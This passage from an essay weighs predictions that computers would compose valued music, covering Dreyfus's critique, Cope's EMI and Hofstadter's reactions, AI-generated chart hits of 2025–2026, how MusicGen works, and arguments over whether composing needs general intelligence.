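For music, Sullivan had no candidate and asked the list for one. Anders Sandberg, another subscriber, proposed Cope's program, which imitated famous composers, though he thought it was probably best described as "computer assisted composition". In November, Sullivan (1997) cited a newspaper report in *Music* that an audience had mistaken one of the program's pieces for genuine Bach. The imitation is impressive, but Simon's prediction was that critics would value the music, and a listener can mistake even a dull piece for a minor work by Bach.

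The prediction is hard to score because its date of fulfilment depends almost entirely on how one reads it. If one competent judge is enough and "interesting" counts as considerable value, the Illiac had already fulfilled the prediction when Simon made it. Nothing that Sandberg or Sullivan mentioned would pass if most professional critics had to rank the music with good human work, knowing that a computer wrote it and that nobody edited it or chose the best pieces. Simon and Newell loosened the wording in 1958, when they and Shaw wrote of music "regarded as aesthetically significant" without saying by whom.

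Blind judging would settle only part of this, because knowing who made a work can change how people value it, as with the imitation Mondrian. According to BBVA OpenMind, this effect is likely to be smaller for jokes than for pictures. To make the prediction testable, Simon would have had to say who the critics were, what they would know, and what music they would compare the computer's with.

### Dreyfus's criticism

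The mathematician Richard Bellman objected almost at once. Simon and Newell (1958) report in *Letter to the Editor* that he thought the predictions incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a longer attack. The RAND Corporation had hired him to evaluate its AI research programme, which Brey (2001) says Newell and Simon headed.

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, published two years before the deadline, Dreyfus (1965) compared the predictions with what programs could do. Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in 1960. Another program had proved that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, which was not important new mathematics. W. R. Ashby, a leading researcher, had praised it for finding a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus found that the proof was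 attributed to Pappus, who lived around AD 300.

Theorem proving also provided evidence against the role Simon gave to heuristics. The Logic Theorist had proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic. Hao Wang's program proved all 52 in less than five minutes without heuristics. Chollet's point that a chess program can match people by taking shortcuts therefore applies to theorem provers too.

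Dreyfus thought AI researchers kept solving the easy part of a problem quickly and then wrongly assuming the rest would follow at the same rate. He traced their difficulties to three human abilities that programs lacked. People are dimly aware of things they are not attending to, can tell what is essential from what is incidental, and can cope with ambiguity without first listing every possible meaning. He concluded that real progress on tasks that needed these abilities would require "computers of an entirely different sort", for which the only existing model was the brain.

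Dreyfus's paper hardly discusses music, but its argument applies there too. Hiller and Isaacson had noted that tradition credits composers with an "aural sensibility" as well as a knowledge of technical rules, and that a computer would depend entirely on people to code this sensibility. Simon expected that people could do so. If Dreyfus was right, much of it could not be coded, and giving the Illiac more counterpoint rules would never have been enough.

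The AI researcher Seymour Papert replied in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, which addresses, among other things, the charge that Simon had hidden the difficulties of chess. In *AI prediction case study 2*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh examine Dreyfus's own paper as a famous prediction about AI. Dreyfus was right that Simon's timetable was much too short, but later events went against his diagnosis on chess. Deep Blue, a digital computer, won largely by searching enormous numbers of positions, without needing any of the three human abilities. Its victory did not vindicate Simon's account of how people think either, since no human player searches on that scale.

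Dreyfus's doubts about explicit rules have lasted better. In an essay, he and his brother Stuart contrast the school of Simon and Newell, which relied on logic and symbols, with one that simulated networks of neurons and took learning as its model of intelligence. Given examples, a network can learn patterns that nobody knows how to put into words. But engineers run such networks on digital computers, so the lack of written rules was no reason to wait for a different sort of machine.

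There were early examples of this in music in the 1990s. BBVA OpenMind describes HARMONET, in which a neural network learned what role each chord should play and ordinary rules filled in the inner voices. With an extension called MELONET, it could produce Baroque-style variations on a melody. Its makers, who had a stake in its success, compared the results to the work of an experienced organist. They had not needed to write down everything an organist knows by ear, because the network could learn some of it from existing music.

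## Hofstadter's forecast and the program that imitated Bach and Chopin

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter asked how a self can arise from matter that has none. Near the end of the book, he guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and that machines would not compose beautiful music for a long time because doing so requires emotions and life experience. Simon and Newell had treated composing as one more kind of problem solving, but Hofstadter thought that neither chess nor music could be separated from the rest of the mind.

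### The argument of 1979

Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* quotes Hofstadter's forecast that any program that could beat everyone at chess would be as temperamental as a person. If invited to play, it might answer, "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry."

His argument about music runs roughly like this:

1. Beautiful music expresses emotions as complex as ours.
2. A program can write music that expresses such emotions only if it has them itself.
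3. A program can have them only if it has lived in the world and felt what happened to it.
4. No program will live such a life for a long time.
5. Therefore no program will write beautiful music for a long time.

The argument is valid. Strictly, its premises require emotions and experience rather than general intelligence, but Hofstadter expected a machine to acquire them together. UC Santa Cruz's *Can Computers Compose?*, a press release for a 1996 debate, says he believed a machine would need full human intelligence, and even consciousness, to compose deep and original music. On this view, composing such music is AI-complete. The musicologist Martin Rohrmeier has since defended his own version of this claim.

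Jefferson, the surgeon, would have dismissed a fine concerto if the machine that wrote it felt nothing. Hofstadter predicted that no such machine would write one, which makes his view easier to refute. But he allowed that programs might imitate the surface features of earlier music, so anyone who offers a counterexample has to show that it is more than a shallow imitation.

### How EMI composed

The best candidate came from David Cope, a composer at UC Santa Cruz. In 1981 he was stuck on a commission and began writing a program to help. Cope recalls in *Experiments in Musical Intelligence* that he wanted it to model his style well enough to suggest the next note or the next ten bars. He found he knew too little about his own style to describe it, so he turned to classical composers. His first version followed rules for combining voices, as the Illiac had. Its music was correct but lifeless,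 and every new style needed a new set of rules. So he gave the program a database of scores to take apart and recombine. By 1987 he had a working system, Experiments in Musical Intelligence, or EMI, pronounced "Emmy".

Fragments joined at random make gibberish, so the hard part is deciding which may follow which. *Artificial Intelligence and Musical Creativity* (Hutson, 2003) describes three of EMI's methods. The first, voice-hooking, allows a fragment to follow another only if it begins with the notes that followed the earlier fragment in the original score. EMI also labels notes and chords by their tension, as statements, preparations, extensions, antecedents or consequents, and allows these labels only in certain orders, much as grammar restricts the order of nouns and verbs. Finally, it looks for signatures, patterns of four to ten notes that appear with small variations in at least two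 of a composer's works, and puts versions of them into the new piece.

Suppose a composer left three tunes in C major, from which EMI has cut these fragments. The notes and labels are invented.

| Fragment | Melody | Bass | What came next in the source | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening of tune 1 | E F G | C | A over F | Statement |
| Middle of tune 2 | A G F | F | E over C | Antecedent |
| Close of tune 3 | E D B C | C G G C | Nothing | Consequent |

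EMI starts with the opening of tune 1. In that tune, the next notes are an A in the melody over an F in the bass, so EMI searches the other tunes for a fragment that begins with those notes and finds the middle of tune 2. The next notes there are an E over a C. Both the close of tune 3 and the opening of tune 1 begin that way, but the opening would restart the melody. EMI chooses the close because a consequent should follow an antecedent. If tune 2 also ended with E D B C, that pattern would be a signature, and EMI would keep it whole.

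The new melody is E F G A G F E D B C. The composer never wrote it, but did write the steps at its joins, G to A and F to E. EMI needed no rule explaining why E D B C sounds like an ending, because it could copy an ending from the scores. In Outlook India's *Sounds Like Bach*, Hofstadter compares the method to a jigsaw puzzle, in which each piece must fit its neighbours and make sense at its place in the picture.

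The real program used far more fragments and worked on several scales. It gave each group of notes the average tension of its members, labelled the groups, and then did the same with groups of groups. According to *Early Cope*, a set of lecture slides, the results could be quite good locally but often lacked higher-level structure.

### Cope's own share

Cope made many musical decisions himself. He chose the input works, which had to be similar in tempo, range and instruments. He also adjusted how alike two patterns must be to count as the same signature. Overly strict settings make EMI miss signatures that a listener would recognize, and overly loose ones make it find false signatures. *David Cope and Emily* (2010) describes how Cope came to think that Bach's character lay in the many small places where Bach broke his own rules. Cope then added some randomness and weighted parts of the music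 by his own feel for their "storytelling" power.

He also decided which pieces went on the CD that Hutson used to test listeners. Selection like this can matter a lot. If only one piece in twenty were good enough to fool a professor, someone who generated fifty would have a 92 per cent chance of getting at least one that could. To judge the program alone, a researcher would have to draw its pieces at random, as Hiller and Isaacson did with the Illiac's melodies. Cope did not want to separate the program from its makers. He called the computer a tool, and thought that music people compose with algorithms is as much theirs as any other music they write.

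### The listening tests

When Hofstadter lectured on EMI around North America, he played his audiences a handful of short pieces for two voices, told them that at least one was by Bach and at least one by EMI, and had them vote on which were which. Usually about two thirds of the audience picked out the real Bach, but some of them must have been guessing. If everyone who couldn't tell had an even chance of being right, only a third of the audience could tell, since that third plus half of the others makes two thirds.

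At the Eastman School of Music in Rochester, New York, Hofstadter played one mazurka by Chopin and one by EMI. Nearly all the composition and theory teachers took EMI's mazurka for Chopin's. This result is more impressive than the Bach vote but harder to interpret. Listeners who heard no difference should have split about evenly. A nearly unanimous wrong answer suggests that they heard a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it, perhaps because EMI's piece had more of the gestures they expected from Chopin. The teachers also all judged the same two pieces, so an untypical mazurka by Chopin could explain the result.

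Hutson, writing in 2003, knew of no formal studies. He reports that most non-musicians were right about half the time and most musicians did only slightly better, but he does not say how many people listened or to how many pieces. He played the CD for two composers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Peter Child thought a piece by EMI was human work, though rather dull. He also praised the part-writing in an imitation of Bach after Hutson had told him it was a fake. John Harbison could not decide between a real Bach and an imitation, but he correctly identified the Chopin. He said one of the fakes contained very authentic fragments, "but the syntax was screwed up".

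So some of EMI's short pieces could fool trained musicians some of the time, but nobody knows how often a typical piece would have done so. Fooling a listener also doesn't show that the music is beautiful, and Hofstadter's own reaction is better evidence of that.

### Four explanations

In the spring of 1995 Hofstadter found a mazurka by EMI in one of Cope's books and played it through several times at his piano. He had revered Chopin all his life and felt certain that no imitation could fool him. He also knew that a program had written this one, which should have prejudiced him against it. Even so, it seemed to him expressive, slightly nostalgic and not at all plagiarized. He says he would have paid EMI little or no attention if he had read only a description of how it worked. This is one man's response to one piece, though he had good reasons to resist it.

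Hofstadter tried to explain the experience in his lectures, in *Sounds Like Bach*, and in "Staring Emmy Straight in the Eye", his essay in Cope's book *Virtual Music* (2001). In his gloomier moods he saw three possible lessons: Chopin was a lot shallower than he had thought, or music was, or the human mind was. He also wondered how far listeners are fooled when they respond to gestures they associate with a composer. This suggests another explanation, that EMI borrowed its depth from the composers it copied.

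EMI's success is hard to attribute to a weakness in Chopin's music, since EMI also imitated Bach well. The ease of imitating a style is also little evidence of what it took to invent it, because EMI could find the signatures in Chopin's mazurkas only after Chopin had written them.

The idea that music is shallow is more plausible, at least in the sense that a composer can do a lot with patterns alone. Davis thinks that music was the one part of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that did not work, because music does not denote anything. If he is right, recombination should succeed more easily in music than in prose. A sentence assembled from pieces of other sentences may be false or absurd, and a reader who knows the subject will notice, whereas a mazurka makes no claims that could be false. But the votes that Hofstadter reports were on short pieces, and EMI was weak at large-scale structure, so its methods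 may have been unable to capture much of what is in a symphony.

Hofstadter's remaining worry was about people. He had always taken music as a message from one soul to another, and now music composed by a program without a soul had moved him. His experience shows that a piece can move a listener even if the program that wrote it felt nothing, but not that the listener's feeling is shallow, since landscapes also move people and nobody composed them. It shows even less about the mind as a whole. Hofstadter feared that a mechanism thousands or millions of times simpler than a brain might produce the music that touched him most. That would mean composing such music does not need a whole brain, but some of the many other things brains do may still need all that complexity.

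Cope's early failure supports the explanation that EMI borrowed its depth from the music it was given. His program wrote lifeless music when it had only rules, but after he gave it real scores, it wrote a mazurka that shook an admirer of Chopin. Cope also changed the method and kept improving it for years, so the scores may not account for the whole difference, but the improvement is what we should expect if much of the expression came from them. The explanation could also be tested. If it is right, EMI should have produced dull music from dull scores, and it should have been unable to produce a fine style unlike anything in its database.

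Cope answered that people borrow too, telling UC Santa Cruz that composers very rarely invent new sounds and mostly recombine those they have heard. Hutson makes the related point that if composing in an existing style is never creative, then Beethoven's second to ninth symphonies were not creative. Both are good replies to the claim that borrowing rules out creativity, but they do not show that EMI added as much to what it borrowed as Beethoven did. Beethoven's later symphonies went far beyond his first, while Cope built EMI to stay within a style and, in Chollet's terms, it started with very large priors.

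In 1996 Hofstadter still thought that EMI lacked a "motivating core", which people get from emotion, desire and a lifetime of experience. If EMI's music got its depth from the composers it imitated, he could have been right about this and still have found the mazurka moving, because Chopin had a motivating core and EMI had his scores. This would save a weaker version of Hofstadter's second premise, that beautiful music depends on *somebody's* emotions. But the weaker version doesn't support his forecast, because a program wouldn't need to live a life of its own if it could draw on the plentiful music by people who have.

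### Deep Blue and the chess forecast

The chess forecast is much easier to judge. Davis wrote his review after Kasparov won his first match against Deep Blue, in 1996, and already considered the forecast "thoroughly disproved". The machine could beat almost anyone, but it could not answer "What is checkmate?", let alone talk about poetry. But Davis thought Hofstadter was right about something more important, which is that people can step outside a game and think about it from a higher level. Kasparov had won by finding the machine's weaknesses.

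In 1997 Deep Blue won the rematch. Davis had expected that a later machine might overcome this human advantage in chess, but he held that a reasoner who can think abstractly would still be far more adaptable than one who cannot. Deep Blue's win was no evidence against that view, since the machine only played chess. It did refute Hofstadter's claim that nobody could build an unbeatable chess program without also building an adaptable reasoner.

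### Hofstadter on language models

Language models changed Hofstadter's mind more than EMI had. *Sounds Like Bach* ends without a settled view, but in a June 2023 interview, partly transcribed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he spoke of his core beliefs collapsing. He had expected it to take hundreds of years for a machine to come anywhere near a human mind. Then machines began to reach goals he had thought unreachable, and he named Deep Blue's victory, Go, translation and writing poetry. He was particularly surprised that language models are feed-forward networks, in which signals pass in only one direction, because he would never have expected such a network to think deeply. Perhaps, he said, the mind was not as complex as he had imagined when he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. This was the most pessimistic of his three lessons from EMI, and he now drew it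 from language models, which have far broader abilities.

In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) notes a related difficulty for the book. He and many other readers concluded from the book that the secret of intelligence lay in self-reference and "strange loops". Yet nobody had to build self-reference into the models of 2026, which can discuss themselves and Gödel's theorem better than most people. A model does read its own earlier words as it writes, but Aaronson regards that as mere feedback. His observation leaves open whether something like a strange loop forms during training, and whether the models' abilities depend on it.

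The models alarmed Hofstadter, but he did not admire their writing. In July 2023 he wrote in *The Atlantic* that they "glibly and slickly rehash words and phrases". The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) quotes him as calling it a deep mistake to trust such systems as authorities about the world, when they have never experienced anything outside text. This is close to saying that any depth in a model's prose, as in EMI's music, comes from the human work it imitates. Marcus's *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?* prints Hofstadter's sceptical reply to a reader who believed that a model was conscious. Hofstadter had received dozens of similar emails, full of excited phrases that models had concocted.

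In *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, Horgan (2025) asked Hofstadter whether ChatGPT still scared him, and Hofstadter said that all of today's AI did. In the 1990s, Hofstadter had written an essay titled "Who will be we, in 2493?" about whether humanity's machine successors would count as "us". He had since changed the year to 2093 and was now considering 2033.

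His latest statement is a May 2026 paper, "Is there an 'I' in AI?", which kwnorton quotes at length in the blog essay *Strange Recursive Loops Versus Natural Recursive Spirals*. Hofstadter now holds that words have meaning when they behave like the things they stand for, and that language models' words do so "albeit only to a limited degree, so far". He asked a model how to stack a book, a laptop, nine eggs, a bottle and a nail. It gave a sensible answer but added that the upright nail's sharp tip would stop the nail from rolling off. Blunders like this make him doubt again whether models have concepts at all, and he calls the doubt "a huge relief". Even so, he suspects that a machine with a real "I" may exist by about 2033.

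EMI could not have made the mistake about the nail, because its music contained no claims. A language model that only rehashed other people's phrases would blunder constantly when asked about an unfamiliar pile of objects, but apart from the nail, the answer was sensible. Borrowing therefore explains less of what a language model does than of what EMI did. However, Hofstadter's later statements are mainly about machines that think or have selves, and they do not settle whether a machine without feelings could compose great music.

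### What is left of the forecasts

Hofstadter knew that EMI had written the mazurka, played it repeatedly and still found it expressive. Someone could call the mazurka a forgery, as the book allowed, but it seems more reasonable to accept that a program with no emotions can write a short, expressive piece in a style that people have already created, given their scores and a skilled musician to set it up. Anyone who still defends the music forecast has to say what would count against it. They can't answer that the composer must have feelings, because the forecast was supposed to show that beautiful music requires them.

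Cope designed EMI to reproduce old kinds of beauty, so it did not test the more ambitious part of Hofstadter's 1979 forecast, that programs would not discover new kinds for a long time. It also did not show that a program could write a great symphony, or that EMI's average piece was any good without Cope's help.

A forecaster who believed Hofstadter in 1979 would have had to conclude in 1997 that Deep Blue was generally intelligent, or else give up the belief that chess required general intelligence. Everyone gave up the belief, and EMI justifies the same conclusion about composing mazurkas. Its mazurkas should hardly have raised anyone's estimate of how near general intelligence was, because the method needed only a stock of good scores and a way to join fragments of them. A program that started with no more knowledge of music than a child has, and went on to create a style that musicians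 wanted to imitate, would be much stronger evidence that general intelligence was near.

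## AI-generated songs on the charts in 2025 and 2026

EMI took a skilled composer years to build, and people still had to perform the notes it produced. By 2025 anyone could type a description into a program such as Suno and get a finished recording with synthetic vocals. Some reached the charts, which means many people with no special interest in AI had chosen to buy or stream them.

### The chart entries

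In November 2025 "Walk My Walk", by an act called Breaking Rust, went to No. 1 on Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart. TRT World reports that Breaking Rust has never claimed to use AI, but the credits name no human singer and the promotional clips are clearly AI-generated. The chart counts only paid downloads, and about a thousand sales are enough to appear on it, according to ArtistDirect's *Major Record Labels Push Global Chart Rules to Exclude Unlicensed AI Music* (2026). Streams are better evidence of an audience. Thubron's *This AI country singer just became Billboard's number one* reports that Breaking Rust had 1.6 million U.S. streams, enough for No. 9 on Billboard's Emerging Artists chart.

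Xania Monet, a virtual singer, had entered the American charts that September. "Let Go, Let God" reached No. 21 on Hot Gospel Songs, according to Pulse Nigeria's *AI-generated song tops global iTunes chart*. Music Times reports that the act also appeared on Adult R&B Airplay, a radio chart. In January 2026, three AI-generated songs were in the weekly Russian top ten of the statistics service TopHit, the highest at No. 3 (Gazeta.ru, *ИИ потеснил Ваню Дмитриенко в чартах*, 2026).

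On 17 April 2026, "Celebrate Me", by an AI act called IngaRose, was the best-selling song on iTunes in the United States and worldwide. It was still at No. 4 in May, when Showbiz411's *More Fake AI Songs on iTunes Top 100* (2026) raised the question of whether someone was manipulating the chart. The article offers no evidence of this, but the question is fair, because the streaming service Deezer had said in June 2025 that seven in ten streams of AI-generated tracks on its platform were fraudulent.

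"Rubberz" is the first AI-generated song known to have reached the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart, which combines streams, radio play and sales (Exame's *Qual a música mais ouvida da semana?* (2026)). Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin released the 1980s-style synth-pop song in June 2026, and it peaked at No. 58. He denied that it was AI-generated. The producer Medasin then showed that the program Treblo, formerly Sonauto, could easily reproduce the song's voice, and pointed out that one audio snippet had "Sonauto" in its filename. Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Seemingly Confirmed As AI-Generated By Treblo Exec* (2026) ran the song through Treblo's own detector, which returned "Very likely Treblo". The company claims a false-alarm rate below 1 in 10,000. Even if the true rate were 1 in 100, this result and the filename together would be strong evidence. Complex took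 a later statement by Flexin as an admission that he had used AI, but he still says AI had nothing to do with the recording.

The biggest success so far is a South Korean rock ballad, "The Adult I Dreamed Of", by an AI project called MEOMURU. Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI-generated ballad conquers Melon chart* reports that it topped YouTube's daily chart of trending music videos on 2 September 2026, was No. 29 on the streaming service Melon's Top 100 by 2 October, and reached No. 1 on 13 November. It stayed there for more than a week, ahead of new singles by girl groups with devoted fans. On 29 November it also won *Inkigayo*, a television chart show, with a great many listeners but almost no organized fans. The Korea Daily's *AI musician Meomure* (2026) reports that 4,883 of its 4,997 points came from streaming and 1 from viewers' advance votes.

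The music critic Park Hee-a told The Korea Times that the song's No. 1 ranking matters because the public can no longer tell AI music from human music (*AI-generated song's chart success draws mixed reactions*, 2026). A chart can't establish this because it doesn't record whether listeners can tell the difference. Deezer and the pollster Ipsos did ask listeners to tell them apart, in a blind test. But The Korea Times' *AI-assisted songs storm Korean music charts* (2026) reports that many listeners learned only afterwards that the voice was artificial.

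By the end of November 2026, no AI-generated song was known to have entered the top 40 of the Hot 100, the milestone that surveys of forecasters use. Chart rules may soon make such milestones harder to interpret, because the absence of AI songs from a chart that excludes them is not evidence about their quality. Stereogum's *Australia Bans AI-Generated Songs From Music Charts* (2026) reports that the Australian Recording Industry Association barred wholly AI-generated tracks from its charts in August. The three largest record companies have proposed that global charts admit only songs made primarily by people.

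### What people contributed

| Song or act | Words | Choosing and editing | Route to listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Walk My Walk" | Credited to Aubierre Rivaldo Taylor, a name otherwise linked only to another AI project | Unclear | Downloads, streams, AI-generated clips |
| Xania Monet | Telisha Jones, a poet | Jones, using Suno | Gospel and R&B audiences, radio |
| "Celebrate Me" | Unclear | Unclear | iTunes purchases |
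| "Rubberz" | Disputed | Flexin and a producer, Purps On The Beat, say they made the song | A known rapper, his label, snippets before release |
| "The Adult I Dreamed Of" | Lee Yong-seok and Choi Sung-hyuk | Lee and Choi | Short videos, with no television promotion at first |

Lee and Choi are professional songwriters who have worked for Korean singers for about a decade. According to The Korea Times' *AI music tops local chart* (2026), they wrote the ballad's words, had Suno produce the melody, arrangement and vocals, then revised the melody and chords and corrected the voice's unnatural Korean pronunciation. They say they spent about a month on a later single, generating melodies in Suno, moving the promising parts into a music editor, reworking the chords, and feeding the result back into Suno. People recorded the guitars, basses and choruses and did the final mixing.

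So Korea JoongAng Daily's description, "composed and sung entirely by AI", overstates the program's role. Lee and Choi may understate it. They have a reason to stress their own share, since Korean law protects only human contributions to a song and they receive no songwriting royalties for this one. Flexin had a reason to deny using Treblo, and Treblo, a four-person company according to Gazetteer SF's *How San Francisco gave 'Rubberz' its bounce*, had a reason to claim credit for a hit.

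Melon also rejects tracks that consist only of a program's response to a prompt. If its reviewers apply the rule properly, a song that a machine made alone could not have topped the chart, however popular it was. "Rubberz" comes closer to unaided machine work. Medasin found that Treblo reused phrases from the song's lyrics, which suggests that the program may have written them. But an established performer and a record label backed "Rubberz". None of these songs is a clear case of a machine reaching a large audience without a person writing, choosing or promoting the music.

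### How a music generator works

Suno and Treblo have not published the full designs of their systems. Meta released a similar program, MusicGen, in 2023 with its code and a technical description, which show how such a program can work.

A recording at MusicGen's quality contains 32,000 measurements of air pressure per second, too many for a network to predict one at a time, so a first network compresses the sound. It cuts each second into 50 slices and describes each slice with four tokens. Each token is the number of an entry in a fixed list of 2,048 sound patterns. The first token identifies the closest pattern, the second gives the best correction for the remaining error, and the third and fourth correct what is still left. Similarly, one could build 7.38 by adding 7 from one list, 0.4 from a second and −0.02 from a third.

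Each token takes 11 bits, so a second of music needs 50 × 4 × 11, or 2,200 bits. At 16 bits per measurement, the original needs 512,000 bits. The tokens are about 230 times more compact, and the first network can turn them back into sound with little audible loss.

A second network learns to predict the tokens. During training, it receives the opening of a real recording and a written description of the recording, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure adjusts the network to make the token that actually came next more probable. To produce new music, the program draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and repeats. The Markov chain in the *Illiac Suite* worked similarly, but Hiller and Isaacson set its probabilities by hand, whereas MusicGen learns them and can take into account up to thirty seconds of earlier sound.

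The written description steers the choice. A third network, trained on text, turns the words into lists of numbers that the predictor consults at every step. MusicGen also exaggerates their effect by scoring each token twice, once with the description and once without:

$$s = s_{\text{without}} + 3\,(s_{\text{with}} - s_{\text{without}})$$

If the words "sad piano" raise a token's score from 1.0 to 1.2, the program uses 1.6 instead. A higher score makes the token more probable, so the music follows the description more closely.

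Other generators, such as Stable Audio Open, use denoising. They compress a recording into continuous numbers, called latents, and learn to remove random noise added to them. To make a new piece, they start with pure noise and clean it up in steps, guided by the text.

Neither method requires ability outside music. Every token MusicGen can produce stands for a bit of sound, so it could not play chess or answer a question about the tune it had just made. It would score about as low on Legg and Hutter's measure as the song program in the toy example. A commercial product may do more, for instance by using a language model to write lyrics, but then any wider ability comes from the language model.

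Meta trained MusicGen on about 20,000 hours of music. A person could hear that much in 18 years by listening for three hours a day, but would also learn to do many other things in that time. In Chollet's terms, Meta used data to give the model skill at one kind of task. The record companies allege in their lawsuits that Suno and its rival Udio trained their models on copyrighted recordings on a massive scale.

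### One song in 260 million

Suno produces 7 million songs a day, according to an unpublished company presentation that Billboard obtained and Music Times describes. That is about 2.6 billion a year, so if ten songs from a year's output reached a chart, the rate would be one in 260 million.

A program that makes this many songs can have hits without being good on average. Suppose song quality follows a bell curve, and a song must be five standard deviations above the program's average to have a chance of charting. Only about one song in 3.5 million is that good, but 2.6 billion songs would include roughly 750 of them. A forecaster who hears one and assumes it is typical will badly overestimate the program.

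Much of the taste behind an AI-generated hit comes from the people who select it. Someone has to find the good songs, and a single day's output would take 40 years to hear at three minutes a song. Users of the program make the first selection when they keep one version and discard the rest. People who pick background music for their videos make another, which is how the Korean ballad spread.

But one in 260 million makes the program look worse than it is, because many of those songs must be jokes, birthday presents or abandoned experiments that nobody meant for the charts. Deezer was receiving up to 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in late 2025, or about 18 million a year. If ten of those were hits, the rate would be one in 1.8 million.

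Human songs rarely become hits either, so a fair comparison needs the share of releases that chart for both groups. Kielty (2026) reports in *Nearly 40% of New Music Released Was AI-Generated, a New Study Finds* that nearly 40 per cent of newly released music was AI-generated or AI-assisted. If, hypothetically, those songs made up only 1 per cent of new chart entries, a release without AI would have been about 66 times as likely to chart. Even that ratio would partly reflect the large sums record labels spend on their artists, not just the music.

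Lee and Choi have not published how many versions of their ballad they rejected. Suno deserves much more credit for the song if they kept their third attempt than if they kept their three-hundredth.

### Rohrmeier's four challenges

Rohrmeier (2022) argues in *On Creativity, Music's AI Completeness, and Four Challenges for Artificial Musical Creativity* that composing is AI-complete. His claim is about the whole range of what people do when they make music, and he supports it with four things a machine would need to cover that range. The charts would be strong evidence against the narrower claim that every good song requires general intelligence, but he doesn't make that claim.

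Rohrmeier argues that an AI composer would need a model of how listeners hear, because surprising or teasing them requires knowing what they expect. His example is a joke on Mozart's "Rondo alla Turca" in which the player repeats a short pattern higher and higher until the piano runs out of keys. The joke works only if the audience knows the piece and the player can judge when repetition becomes absurd. A network may be able to learn such effects from recordings that already contain them, but Rohrmeier holds that inventing an effect absent from the data requires feedback from a model of the listener. He allows this model to be implicit, and a network that predicts how songs continue has presumably learned some of what listeners expect. The chart songs show that AI can produce familiar effects, but not whether it can invent new ones.

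Music also refers to the world. When Jimi Hendrix played "The Star-Spangled Banner" at Woodstock in 1969, he imitated sirens and guns on his guitar, and people took it as a protest against war. The Korean ballad is about finding that adult life is not what one imagined as a child, and listeners in their thirties and forties responded to that. But Lee and Choi put that theme in the lyrics, so the song doesn't show that Suno could have done so.

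The third challenge is that music is shaped by the human body. Dance rhythms suit human limbs, and piano music suits two hands. Generators have done better at this than one might expect of programs without bodies, because recordings include the physical sounds of performance. A network can copy the sound of a singer taking a breath even if it has no concept of breathing. The copying is imperfect, since Lee and Choi had to repair the pronunciation. It also doesn't show that a generator could write for an instrument absent from its training recordings by working out what a player's hands could manage.

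Finally, composers invent the task as well as carrying it out, which Rohrmeier calls creativity at the meta-level. Antônio Carlos Jobim had the idea of building the main part of a samba on a single note. György Ligeti wrote a set of pieces, each using one more pitch than the last. His achievement was thinking of the rule, since anyone could program a computer to follow it. No comparable invention by AI is known in the chart songs. The closest may be the decision to have a Los Angeles rapper release synth-pop in a British accent, which Flexin presumably made himself.

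Rohrmeier explicitly sets aside "specific style replication" as a narrower problem. The chart songs are all in existing styles (country, gospel, synth-pop and the rock ballad), and Stereogum called one of them, "Rubberz", a "genuinely terrible synthpop pastiche". The songs therefore don't refute Rohrmeier's argument, and nobody can use that argument to infer from a hit that general intelligence is near. He also defines creativity partly by whether a solution is hard for other minds to find, and a chart position is not evidence of that.

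One of the difficulties he described has shrunk since 2022. He wrote that many programs still could not keep track of a piece over long stretches, so they wandered between good moments. Songs that people replay for months probably hold together, at least for the few minutes a pop song lasts. If so, programs improved at this without anyone building a general reasoner, which is a reason to doubt that solving every difficulty on his list requires one.

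Rohrmeier's standard is also very demanding. Few human songwriters could embed a fugue in a sonata, and many have never written a musical joke. He can answer that a person could learn to do these things, and that he means this capacity to learn. That is a reasonable definition of general musical ability, but a forecaster who wants to know when a machine will have a hit is asking about a much smaller task.

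### Arielli on whether machine art needs general intelligence

The philosopher Emanuele Arielli takes up the same question in a chapter of *Artificial Aesthetics* (Manovich and Arielli, 2024). He starts by noting that many beautiful things, such as snowflakes and spider webs, require no mind to make them, only someone to admire them. A simple program could design wallpaper, and one that learned which combinations of ingredients people enjoy could invent good dishes. A novel seems to require much more, because its writer has to know how people live and what they care about. Arielli asks where to draw the line and which kinds of music fall on each side, but he does not answer either question.

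The charts show that systems without general intelligence can produce a melody, an arrangement and a singing voice in an established popular style, just as they can produce the wallpaper. Lyrics are a harder case, because people wrote them for the Korean ballad and for Xania Monet.

Arielli adds that if some art did require general intelligence, the requirement would not be specific to art. A machine with general intelligence could write novels just as it could do any other human job. This suggests a weakness in treating music as a special test. Rohrmeier's hardest examples are hard largely because they draw on an understanding of politics, humour and other people, which a machine could also show by discussing those subjects in plain words.

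The chapter suggests that general intelligence may be superfluous, because engineers might always be able to build a system that mimics human creativity, however complex. This is plausible for one style at a time but less plausible for everything at once. A system that could mimic any musician would have to be able to write a funny song about this morning's news, which requires understanding the news and knowing what people find funny about it. Someone might still call this mimicry, but a system that could do it for any subject would have much of general intelligence, as defined by performance. Rohrmeier would be right about that system, though a machine could have had hits long before such a system existed.

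## Blind tests of AI poems, stories and songs

Blind tests remove the influence of fame and promotion, which help some songs chart. Researchers may ask people which works a machine made, which they like more, or which are better. Headline writers often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another. But a listener can prefer a jingle to a string quartet, think the quartet is better music, and not know that a program wrote both.

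### Poems that readers took for human work

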